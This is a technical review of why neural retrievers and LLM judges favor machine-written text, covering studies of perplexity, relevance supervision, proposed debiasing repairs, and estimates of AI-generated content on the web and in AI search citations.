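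Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of style by having models grade selections instead of generated text. Models showed no self-preference when the selections were unlabeled, but they gave a selection a higher score when it was labeled as their own, even if another model had made it. The unlabeled result suggests that wording accounts for much of the self-preference in other studies. It is also evidence against agreement as a general explanation for self-preference, since a model would presumably agree with its own selections.

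A model's behavior as a judge may be a poor guide to how it uses sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers in Yang and colleagues' survey, but like the other models in *RAG Collapse*, it cited its own articles more often than their share of the sources would predict. A general preference for its own prose can't easily explain both results. More likely, it cited its articles so often because they drew on the other sources to give a direct and complete answer, which a person's article could also do.

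## Whether retrievers favor machine-written text, and why

A reader model can use only the passages the retriever supplies, so a retriever's preference for machine-written text would affect answers even if the reader had none. The evidence of a preference is firmer for retrievers than for readers, because several widely used retrievers tend to rank a machine paraphrase above the human original, while the readers Chen and colleagues tested mostly treated the two alike. Researchers disagree about whether this source bias comes from the predictability of machine text or from the retrievers' training examples.

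### Two copies of every passage

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, built search collections that pair each original passage with a machine-written paraphrase. They started with SciFact, which has 300 scientific claims and 5,183 paper abstracts, and NQ320K, which has 7,830 questions from Natural Questions and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages. Llama 2 paraphrased every passage without seeing the questions, and ChatGPT also paraphrased the SciFact abstracts. They then ran retrievers on the originals and paraphrases mixed together.

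The design works only if a copy is as relevant as its original. The researchers and some colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which texts were machine-written. The majority judged the two versions equally relevant in every SciFact pair and in 98% of the NQ320K pairs. The retrievers also did about equally well whether they searched only originals or only copies. ANCE, a neural retriever, turns texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. It ranked a relevant abstract first for 38.7% of the SciFact claims when searching the human-written abstracts and for 41.0% when searching the machine-written ones.

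On the mixed collection, the researchers scored each ranking twice, once counting only the human originals as relevant and once counting only the machine copies. When only the first result counts, the score is the percentage of questions whose first result is relevant. ANCE scored 15.3 for the originals and 24.7 for the copies. To compare such gaps across datasets, the researchers divided the difference by the mean of the two scores:

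$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{H - L}{(H + L)/2} \times 100\%,$$

where $H$ is the score for human text and $L$ the score for machine text. For ANCE the difference is −9.4 and the mean is 20.0, so Relative Δ is −47%. Negative values mean that the retriever favors machine text, and the scale runs from −200% to 200%.

ANCE's relative Δ of −47.0% for the first result makes its preference for machine-written text look larger than it is. ANCE ranked a relevant abstract first for 40% of the claims, and 62% of those abstracts were machine copies. Relative Δ shrank to −14.2% for the first five results, probably because the two versions of a passage often rank close together. A reader that receives five passages would then often get both versions, and the bias would mainly affect their order.

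All four neural retrievers in the study favored the Llama 2 copies on both collections. *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 16 datasets on subjects such as medicine and finance. Eight neural retrievers and two neural rerankers all favored machine copies on average, with an overall Relative Δ of −29.7%. By the same conversion, when one of the two versions ranked first, it was the machine copy about 57% of the time. One dataset has 80 questions about events from late 2023 and early 2024, which Llama 2 could not have learned about in training. Relative Δ on that dataset was −39.3%, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on the rewriting model having memorized the material, although 80 questions is a small sample.

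In the Cocktail tests, more accurate systems were also more biased, with a correlation of −0.80 between ranking quality and Relative Δ across the ten models. Larger versions of the same model were also both more accurate and more biased. Dai and colleagues suggest that strong retrievers get some of their accuracy from shortcuts that also favor machine text. But all eight retrievers had trained on MS MARCO, so the benchmark couldn't show whether the bias comes from neural retrieval itself or from that training.

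### Word matching and reranking

Word-matching search gave different results. On SciFact, BM25 put a relevant human abstract first for 26.7% of claims and a Llama 2 copy first for 21.0%, a Relative Δ of +23.9%. Dai and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A paraphrase replaces some of the original's words, and because people also wrote the questions, the questions are likely to be worded more like the human passages. The Llama 2 copies typically kept about 80% of the original's terms on SciFact and 60% on NQ320K.

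But BM25's preference for human text was not stable. With ChatGPT's copies, it showed no preference in its first result. In the Cocktail tests it favored human text by 22.0% on average, but most of that came from three datasets that share the MS MARCO collection, where the figures ran from 72% to 109%. The other 13 averaged 5.3%, and five of them favored the machine copies. When the researchers rewrote SciFact with a slightly different prompt, BM25's preference fell from 23.9% to 1.1%. Word matching doesn't seem to favor human or machine text in general, and the result depends on which words the rewriting model keeps.

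Using word matching for the first stage doesn't remove the bias if a neural reranker follows. When the neural reranker monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results on SciFact, Relative Δ went from +23.9% to −67.3%. Dai and colleagues say first-stage bias carries over into reranking and often grows there, but their own Cocktail averages suggest that the reranker influenced the final order more than the retriever did. After monoT5, the bias was −29.2% with candidates from BM25 and −33.7% with candidates from a strongly biased neural retriever.

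### The predictability explanation

Neural retrievers usually begin as language models. Many are built on BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, which developers then train further to match questions with passages. Dai and colleagues found that machine-written copies have lower perplexity for BERT, meaning their words are easier for it to predict, and suggested that retrievers built on such models can therefore represent those texts more easily.

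Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tested whether low perplexity causes higher scores. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at several temperatures. At lower temperatures, a model picks less likely words less often, so its text is more predictable. Human annotators found few differences in quality between the versions. Passages written at lower temperatures had lower perplexity and got higher relevance scores from ANCE. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets, but they calculated it from averages at each temperature, which usually gives a much tighter fit than individual passages would.

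This is a real intervention, and the best evidence for the explanation. Small differences in meaning between versions could still affect the scores, so the researchers also estimated the effect with a method from economics called instrumental variables. The idea is to find something that changes perplexity without changing the meaning, and to use only that part of the variation. Their choice was authorship, because a machine copy has the same content as its original but lower perplexity. The method first predicts perplexity from authorship and then predicts the relevance score from that prediction. With only two kinds of author, the estimate comes down to a ratio:

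$$\hat{\beta}_2 = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{machine}} - \bar{R}_{\text{human}}}{\bar{P}_{\text{machine}} - \bar{P}_{\text{human}}},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average relevance score and $\bar{P}$ the average perplexity. If machine copies score 0.6 points higher and their perplexity is 2 points lower, the estimate is −0.3 points of score per point of perplexity.

The argument assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes a passage shorter or changes its vocabulary, and the retriever responds to that, the method still attributes the whole gap to perplexity. Machine copies have lower perplexity, so the estimate's denominator is negative, and the estimate is negative whenever the retriever scores machine copies higher, whatever the reason. The estimate therefore measures source bias in units of perplexity, but doesn't independently show that perplexity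 is the cause.

The estimates were also less uniform than the paper's conclusion suggests. Of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, 16 gave a negative effect, and 10 of those were statistically significant. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, only one of the six estimates was significant.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the effect. Training a model to fill in words and training it to match passages each minimize a loss, a number that falls as the model improves at the task. The gradient of a loss shows which small changes would lower it. Under three conditions, the gradients of the two losses with respect to a passage's embedding satisfy

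$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{retrieval}}}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}}{\partial d},$$

where $d$ is the embedding, $K$ is a table of positive numbers and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. So, to a first approximation, changing a passage to make its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. The result also predicts the trade-off in the Cocktail tests, because a better language model would be both a better retriever and more sensitive to perplexity.

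The conditions are demanding. The averaged embeddings of a question and its relevant passage must point in exactly the same direction, the matrix that turns embeddings back into words must have a special form, and training for search must leave the link between embeddings and words intact. The last condition is doubtful because training for search changes the embeddings. Wang and colleagues checked it indirectly by using trained retrievers to predict hidden words. Retrievers that did this better generally ranked passages better too, though Contriever was an exception.

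Their repair follows from the estimate. It subtracts the supposed effect of perplexity from each score:

$$\tilde{R} = \hat{R} - \hat{\beta}_2 P.$$

Since $\hat{\beta}_2$ is usually negative, this adds points to less predictable passages. The method needs only 128 pairs of passages to estimate the effect, and a search engine can compute each passage's perplexity in advance. It reduced the bias in most cases, but often by too little or too much. On a COVID-19 literature collection, one retriever's bias in the top three results went from −73.4% to −37.4%. On SCIDOCS, a BERT retriever with almost no bias (−2.9%) ended up favoring human text by 29.2%.

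The correction usually lowered ranking quality by less than two points out of 100, though the BERT retriever lost almost eight on the COVID-19 collection. It would also rank any hard-to-predict passage higher, including a garbled one.

### Before and after training on MS MARCO

If the bias came from the language model inside the retriever, it should already be there before anyone trains the retriever on relevance. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested this with retrievers that have an "unsupervised" version, which learns to match texts without human relevance judgments, for example by treating two pieces of the same document as a match. The next step is usually relevance supervision, or training on questions paired with passages that people marked as relevant, most often from MS MARCO.

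The table shows Relative Δ for the first result before and after training on MS MARCO. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum of the two scores instead of their mean, which would halve every figure, but the numbers in its tables follow the original definition.)

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
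| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |
| AugTriever, first variant | −11.3% | −75.9% | −95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever, second variant | +8.4% | −71.4% | −91.3% | −5.3% |

Contriever is the clearest case, favoring human text on both collections before the training and machine text on both afterward. The unsupervised versions had no common preference, which counts against the idea that neural retrievers favor machine text by nature.

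Training on MS MARCO seems to pull retrievers toward a preference for machine text, whether their initial preference for it was weaker or stronger. In Xion and Nejdl's figures, the trained retriever favored machine text in seven of eight comparisons, mostly less strongly than the most extreme starting points. Xion and Nejdl conclude that the training consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, but in three of the comparisons it moved the retriever toward human text, because the retriever had started with an extreme preference for machine text.

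The AugTriever results are weak evidence because the training badly damaged the retriever. Before training, the first variant ranked a relevant human abstract first for 21.7% of SciFact claims and a machine copy first for 24.3%. Afterward, the figures were 3.0% and 6.7%, or 9 and 20 of the 300 claims. The Contriever result doesn't have this problem, since Xion and Nejdl used a publicly released version that someone else had trained on MS MARCO.

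The preference varied with the training data. All four retrievers favored human text after training on human-written NQ320K passages, with Contriever reaching +96.4%. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on machine copies of those passages instead, it favored machine text, at −49.7%. Training on SciFact gave mixed results. Part of the NQ320K effect may be familiarity. The training and test questions share a single collection of passages, so a retriever trained on the human versions was probably tested on some of the same texts.

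Xion and Nejdl also tested the predictability explanation directly. They reattached BERT's word-prediction layer to the trained retrievers to compute perplexity from each retriever's own embeddings. For each question, they checked whether the more predictable version of the relevant passage also got the higher relevance score. This should happen well over half the time if retrievers score predictable text higher, but the rates were close to 50% or below it. On SciFact, Contriever reached 42.2% before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after it.

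This weakens the predictability explanation but doesn't refute it. The reattached layer belongs to the original BERT, and if training has changed the retriever's embeddings enough, the perplexity scores may be partly noise, which would push the rate toward 50%. Contriever was also the exception in Wang and colleagues' own test of how well retrievers predict words. Using an outside model's perplexity for each pair would avoid the problem with the reattached layer, but it would no longer measure how well the retriever itself predicts the text.

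### What people mark as relevant

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of the comparison and proposed a mechanism in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets. Five retrievers were trained with relevance supervision, five were general-purpose embedding models trained on a mix of tasks, and three were unsupervised.

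They measured the bias with ΔNDSR@5, which looks at who wrote the top five results and gives higher places more weight. The result at rank $i$ has weight $1/\log_2(1+i)$. The score is the human-written share of the total weight minus the machine-written share, so it runs from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human). Suppose a retriever returns these five passages:

| Rank | Author | Weight |
|---|---|---|
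| 1 | Machine | 1.000 |
| 2 | Human | 0.631 |
| 3 | Machine | 0.500 |
| 4 | Human | 0.431 |
| 5 | Human | 0.387 |

The weights add up to 2.949, of which the human passages have 1.449 (49.1%) and the machine passages have 1.500 (50.9%). ΔNDSR@5 is the human share minus the machine share, or about −0.02. It is slightly negative even though people wrote three of the five passages, because a machine passage ranks first and so has the largest weight. Swapping the first two results would raise the score by 0.25, to about 0.23. A bias of −0.10 is therefore about as large as the effect of swapping the top two results in four out of ten rankings.

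This measure shows which kind of text fills the top of the list. Unlike Relative Δ, it ignores whether the passages are relevant, so a retriever can get a neutral score while returning irrelevant results.

All 70 scores for the five supervised retrievers were negative, and 61 were statistically significant. Scores for the other two groups were mixed. When Huang and colleagues trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, 38 of the 42 scores were negative. Contriever's score on MS MARCO fell from +0.280 to +0.012. On a few datasets where a retriever had strongly favored machine text, the training weakened that preference, as it did in Xion and Nejdl's results.

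Results for the general-purpose models also cast doubt on the trade-off between accuracy and bias. Averaged over the 14 datasets, the general-purpose model BGE was about as accurate as DRAGON, the most accurate supervised retriever, with ranking scores (NDCG@5) of 0.60 and 0.59, but it had hardly any bias (−0.01 versus −0.10). All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier and are small by current standards, so they may not represent the search systems behind today's assistants.

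Length accounts for a large part of the bias. The machine copies in the Cocktail datasets are mostly shorter than the originals, and retrievers tend to favor short passages. When Huang and colleagues used another model to write copies 3% to 45% longer than the originals, the average bias of the five supervised retrievers shrank by more than half, from about −0.105 to −0.047. Some preference for machine text remained even though it was longer.

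To explain the rest, they compared the passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO with the other passages in the collection. The marked passages were more predictable, with perplexity lower by 0.21 standard deviations, and their typical word was slightly rarer in the collection, by 0.05. Machine copies differ from human originals in the same directions, by 0.27 and 0.15. The researchers suggest that people tend to mark clear, well-edited passages as good answers, while the rest of the collection is more uneven. A retriever trained to pick out marked passages could therefore learn to favor smooth prose, and would then favor machine text that it had never seen in training.

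The "rest" of the collection includes relevant passages that nobody marked, so the true gap between relevant and irrelevant passages may differ from the measured one. These features were also very weakly linked to the retrievers' scores. Across about 57.6 million question-passage pairs, the correlation between perplexity and score was between −0.021 and −0.033, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Most of that variation comes from how well a passage matches the question. A tiny effect can still decide the order of two versions of one passage, since their scores are nearly equal, but perplexity and word rarity are probably only a small part of what the retrievers respond to.

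Huang and colleagues found a stronger signal in the embeddings. They subtracted the embedding of each human original from that of its machine copy, which gives the direction in which rewriting moves a passage. For DRAGON, the average direction was similar across datasets, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.51 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They then calculated the direction from unmarked to marked passages in MS MARCO. On most datasets, the two directions were more alike than expected by chance, so machine rewriting moves a passage, on average, partly toward marked passages. Individual passages vary a lot, though. A FEVER passage about the Infinity Watch, a comic-book superhero team, moved partly in the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.22 to the average direction, compared with 0.15 for the dataset as a whole.

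### A meaning part and a surface part

The mathematics behind this mechanism starts from how developers train retrievers. In contrastive training, the retriever sees a question with one marked passage and several negative examples, and learns to score the marked one highest. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the best possible score is

$$S(q,d) = \ln \frac{P^{+}(d \mid q)}{P^{-}(d \mid q)} + c_q.$$

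The fraction compares how likely passage $d$ is to appear as the marked passage for question $q$ with how likely it is to appear as a negative example. The term $c_q$ is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Huang and colleagues describe each passage by its meaning $M$ and its surface features $A$, such as predictability. The score then splits into two parts:

$$S(q,d) = \underbrace{\ln \frac{P^{+}(M \mid q)}{P^{-}(M \mid q)}}_{\text{meaning}} + \underbrace{\ln \frac{P^{+}(A \mid q, M)}{P^{-}(A \mid q, M)}}_{\text{surface}} + c_q.$$

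The surface part is zero if, among passages with the same meaning, the marked passages and the negatives have the same mix of surface features. Suppose instead that 60% of the marked passages with that meaning are in smooth prose, but only 40% of the negatives are. A smooth passage then gains $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points, and a rough one loses the same amount. A machine paraphrase that turns rough prose into smooth prose would score about 0.81 points higher than the original without adding any information.

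This shows how the training data can reward style, but not how much real retrievers reward it, because they have limited capacity and training doesn't reach the ideal score.

### Repairs and their costs

If this mechanism is right, better negative examples should reduce the bias. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different negatives. Some were passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, so the correct answers and the negatives came from the same pool. Others were "mined" from the wider collection: they rank high in a search for the question, but nobody marked them as relevant. Developers like mined negatives because they are hard to tell from correct answers. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets.

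| Negative examples | Bias (ΔNDSR@5) | Ranking quality (NDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages marked relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Those plus one mined passage per question | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Mined passages only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Passages mined from those marked relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The last row is the most informative. Its negatives were found by search, like the mined ones, but they came from the marked pool, and the bias stayed at −0.023. So the source of the negatives seems to matter more than their difficulty. The researchers note that changing the negatives also changes other things, such as how many relevant passages are included by mistake.

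Ranking quality fell slightly on average, from 0.493 to 0.475, but the loss was uneven. Quality did not fall on MS MARCO itself, but on one set of arguments about controversial questions the score fell from 0.418 to 0.350. The average bias makes the repair look more complete than it is, because positive and negative scores cancel out. Ignoring the sign, the average bias fell by about half, from 0.099 to 0.050. On the COVID-19 collection, the bias was still −0.182.

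The researchers' other repair works on a finished retriever. It removes from each passage's embedding the part that lies along the average direction from human to machine text:

$$v' = v - \langle v, n \rangle\, n,$$

where $v$ is the embedding, $n$ is that direction with length 1 and $\langle v, n \rangle$ measures how far $v$ extends along it. They estimated the direction from 1,100 pairs of passages in other datasets, so the method needs no data from the collection it corrects. On five datasets, 10% of the average bias remained for ANCE, 48% for RetroMAE, 52% for coCondenser, 65% for TAS-B and 67% for DRAGON. On all 14 datasets, between 13% and 68% remained. The repair also reduced the bias toward copies by a newer model, Qwen3 32B, in 23 of 25 cases. Compared directly with Wang and colleagues' perplexity correction, it left 51% of the bias on average, against 65%.

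Huang and colleagues don't report ranking quality after this repair, which is a serious gap. By their own analysis, the direction they remove overlaps with the one that separates marked passages from unmarked ones, so removing it could make the retriever less accurate.

Dai and colleagues' earlier repair adds a penalty during training whenever a machine copy scores higher than its original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha \sum \max\{0,\ \hat{r}(q, d^{G}) - \hat{r}(q, d^{H})\}.$$

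Here $d^{G}$ is the machine copy, $d^{H}$ is the human original, $\hat{r}$ is the relevance score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty works in only one direction, so a large $\alpha$ makes the retriever favor human text. On the human-written SciFact collection, ranking quality stayed about the same or improved. The test covered two retrievers and one small dataset. The method also requires a machine copy of every relevant training passage.

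Dai and colleagues point out that neutrality may not be the right target for everyone. A user may not care who wrote a good answer, but a search company that wants people to keep publishing might deliberately favor human text.

### What would separate the two explanations

The two explanations are partly compatible. Predictability is one of the surface features that separate marked passages from the rest, so a retriever could learn to favor it from the training data. Starting from a language model might make this easier, because the embeddings already contain information about how predictable a text is. Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment fits this combined account, since it used retrievers trained on MS MARCO.

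The two accounts conflict over what happens when the training data are balanced. Wang and colleagues' theory links the bias to the overlap between predicting words and matching passages, so the bias should appear in any retriever that meets the theory's conditions, whatever its negative examples. Huang and colleagues' account predicts that the bias will mostly disappear when marked passages and negatives look alike. The experiment with negatives from the marked pool supports the second account, although the remaining bias on some datasets needs another explanation. The unsupervised retrievers that favored human text are also evidence against the bias coming from the language model.

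Results for retrievers trained on Natural Questions are harder to reconcile. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favored human text after training on it, but Huang and colleagues found that Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, also trained on it, favored machine text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. The difference may come from the negatives, the non-matching passages used in training. Karpukhin and colleagues used mined negatives, while Xion and Nejdl describe training on question-passage pairs and mention no mining. Familiarity with the test passages may also have strengthened the preference for human text in Xion and Nejdl's retrievers.

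Repeating the temperature experiment on retrievers that differ only in whether they were trained with balanced or mined negatives would directly test whether the preference comes from the language model or the training data. The language model would be the more likely source if more predictable versions of a passage scored higher in both groups, and the training data would be if this happened only with mined negatives. A stricter test would train a retriever on data where the passages marked relevant are less predictable than the negatives. Under Huang and colleagues' account, this retriever would favor human text, while under Wang and colleagues' theory it would still favor the machine copies.

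## What follows as machine-written text fills the web

A preference for machine-written text matters more when there is more of it for search systems to find. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. Published figures from 2026 for the pages that ChatGPT cites range from 7% to 43%, partly because researchers asked different questions and partly because they counted differently.

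### How detectors produce a percentage

All these counts rely on AI detectors, because pages rarely disclose whether AI wrote them. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, checked 200 pages that a detector had flagged and found none that disclosed the use of AI. Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors, are classifiers trained on large sets of human and machine text. Other detectors use the perplexity gap between human and machine prose by measuring how predictable a text is to language models.

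Researchers then have to decide from the detector's output whether to count each page as machine-written. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from Graphite, the marketing firm where Druck and Smith work, counts a page as machine-written if GPTZero labels it "AI" or "Mixed". A mixed page could be a person's draft that a model polished or a model's draft that a person corrected. GPTZero labeled 6.4% of Graphite's articles "Mixed", so counting them as machine-written can raise the total by several percentage points.

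Graphite also tested three detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8%. On 6,000 new articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, they missed less than 2% on average. But no one had edited those articles, which makes them easy to catch. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and each detector missed about 30%. Some of those articles may have been written by people, but detectors probably do worse on the live web than in tests.

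Researchers who know the error rates can correct a raw count. Suppose a detector flags a share $f$ of all pages, catches a share $s$ of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share $w$ of the human ones. The true machine-written share is then

$$p = \frac{f - w}{s - w}.$$

If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 80% of machine text and wrongly flags 2% of human text, the true share of machine-written pages is 0.18/0.78, or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues applied a much more elaborate correction, in which error rates vary by language, type of site and length of text, to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

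### The share of the web

Two other studies measured different parts of the web. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled English-language pages for the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organization. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published sites from the Internet Archive.

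| Study | Pages counted | Period | Machine-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites | First half of 2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | First quarter of 2026 | 50% |

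Signs of AI are more common on new pages because much of the web predates ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found them in more than a third of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date, so Pew Research Center cautions that the figure doesn't describe the web as a whole.

The studies in the first two rows ran the same detector, Open Pangram, on Common Crawl pages from the same summer, so age doesn't explain the gap between them. Visokay and colleagues report 32.8% for English-only pages, more than three times Pew's figure. If missed pages explained the whole gap, the detector would be catching only 28% of machine text, by the formula above with about 1% of human pages wrongly flagged. It seems more likely that the studies drew the line for AI editing in different places or filtered their pages differently.

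Machine text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links, but on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites. It was on 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. A search engine that favors well-linked sites would therefore show a smaller share of machine text than the web as a whole, even if its ranking formula slightly rewarded machine prose.

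The total machine-written share of the web grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and has grown by 8.1 a year since. Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, so much of the recent growth may come from pages that aren't articles, such as those of shops and small businesses.

### The share of cited pages

Druck and Smith report that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions were machine-written in January 2026, and 42.7% were in June. They classified the pages with GPTZero and counted mixed pages as machine-written. Their 1,002 questions, 843 comparison and 159 open, came from popular Google search terms, Graphite's tool for tracking prompts and the researchers themselves. They left out factual questions and any for which ChatGPT didn't search the web.

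The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the questions that marketers try hardest to influence. In June, the machine-written share was 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for open ones.

Allaham and Diakopoulos found a much lower share when they put 712 real user questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. Pangram classified about 16% of the cited pages it could read as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. They left out pages labeled "Possibly AI", which made up only 1.4% of the total.

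The 7.3% for ChatGPT is somewhat too low, because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't collect. They couldn't collect the text of about 27% of the pages cited across the four tools. If the same was true for ChatGPT, its share among readable pages was about 10%. Mixed pages probably raise Graphite's figure by a few points. Most of the remaining gap likely comes from the questions, though the detectors may differ too. Government sites, which have little machine-written text, supplied a third of the citations among the 25 most-cited domains in this audit.

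Using data from 2025, Graphite found in *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* that 18% of the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were machine-written. That study used a different detector and different questions, so the share didn't necessarily double by January 2026. The rise from January to June 2026 is a better guide to the trend, since Druck and Smith used the same questions and method both times.

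None of these counts shows a preference, because showing one would require knowing which pages the system could have cited instead. Graphite found that machine-written articles made up 14% of articles in Google's results and 7% of those in first place. When a search returned both kinds, the human-written pages tended to rank higher. Most neural retrievers did the opposite in the paired tests, but live search engines also use links and reputation, and may act against spam.

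One study, *User First Intelligence* (Kakimov et al., 2026), did adjust for search rank. It examined questions on high-stakes topics, which Google calls "your money or your life", and found that Google's AI Overviews still cited machine-written documents more often than human-written ones. This is the closest field evidence for a preference at the reading stage. But rank is only a rough stand-in for how directly a page answers the question, so a difference in directness could still explain the result.

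### Adding synthetic pages one at a time

Yu and colleagues simulated a rising share of machine-written text to see how it affects answers. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten real pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 20 articles per question, each merging a random selection of the real pages. The researchers added one article per round to each question's ten pages, raising the machine-written share from zero to 67% over 20 rounds.

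At each stage, a search step picked ten documents and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer with citations. The researchers ran the experiment twice, ranking the documents with BM25 in one run and with GPT-5-nano in the other. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked the answers against MS MARCO's reference answers.

| Search method | Synthetic share of the collection | Synthetic share of the top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers |
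|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

By the last round, about eight of the 20 synthetic articles reached the top ten, compared with two of the ten real pages, so a synthetic article was about twice as likely to rank there. Accuracy barely changed, and with 1,000 questions a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

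The experiment doesn't cleanly measure preference. BM25 counts shared words and can't respond to fluent prose, yet it promoted the synthetic articles about as strongly as GPT-5-nano did. This is probably because the writing prompt told the model to include distinctive search terms from the real pages, which raises BM25 scores. An article that merges several pages also covers more of the question than most single pages.

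The synthetic articles' higher accuracy (67% against 52%) could also explain most of the reader's citation choices. If the documents in the top ten were correct as often as those in the whole collection, a reader that cited only correct documents, whoever wrote them, would give 85% of its citations to synthetic articles in the last BM25 round and 84% in the last GPT-5-nano round. The real figures were 87% and 82%. Correctness explains less at a 33% synthetic share with BM25, where such a reader would give synthetic articles 49% of its citations and the real one gave them 56%. Coverage might account for that gap, or self-preference might, since the same model wrote the articles and the answers.

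Yu and colleagues call the outcome a severe collapse in source diversity, but they measured authorship, not how varied the content was. Some of the "real" pages were probably machine-written too, given Graphite's figures for Google.

### Answers that return to the collection

The articles in that experiment drew on real pages. In an earlier simulation, *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), models first wrote from memory and then from a collection that included their own answers. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four question sets and started with a collection of only human-written text. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, answered the questions without retrieval, and the researchers added these answers to the collection. The system then retrieved documents, the models used them to write new answers, and the researchers added those too, after deleting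 phrases that showed a model had written them. They repeated this process for ten rounds.

Retrieval improved at first in most cases. On TriviaQA, the share of questions with a correct answer somewhere in BM25's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82.0% when the first machine-written answers were added. But between the first round and the last, the same measure fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA, another set of factual questions. The accuracy of the final answers stayed about the same throughout.

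One plausible explanation is that the models' correct answers kept correct text in the top five, while on questions they got wrong, repeated versions of the error could push out the human page that had the right answer. If the models had been getting those questions wrong anyway, accuracy wouldn't fall. But a person reading the results, or a better model, would no longer find the page that could correct the mistake.

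The title comes from a theory in communication research that people stay quiet when they think their opinion is unpopular. In the simulation, human-written pages go unseen because they drop down the rankings.

Five models wrote for the same collection, so the decline doesn't depend on a single model reading its own work. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Horiguchi and colleagues (2025) also had a network of models share one retrieval database, which stood in for the internet. Druck and Smith report that different models' output grew more alike over time in that study. Most of their own simulations ended with a single model giving near-identical answers.

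Using models from several companies may not restore much variety either. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had models choose which papers to cite from a limited set of real scholarly papers, with details such as author prestige hidden. Models from different companies favored the same papers, while the researchers detected no such shared preference among human experts. Even the best combination of models left more than half of the excess concentration in citations. The study examined which papers were chosen, regardless of who or what wrote them, so it suggests that a loss of variety doesn't depend on the sources being machine-written.

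The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of the process, because in them people publish nothing new. On the real web, the central sites that search engines favor also have the least machine-written text.

### Stable accuracy and declining variety

Researchers differ on what it means when accuracy holds steady while more of the sources are machine-written. Yu and colleagues call this "deceptively healthy" because they think the system is losing its basis in human writing and accuracy scores don't measure the loss.

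If each of five independent pages has a 70% chance of being right about some fact, a reader who goes with the majority will be right 84% of the time. If all five pages are rewrites of one original, the majority is right only 70% of the time, though the reader still sees five sources in agreement. A test that only compares the answers with an answer key wouldn't show how many of the sources were independent.

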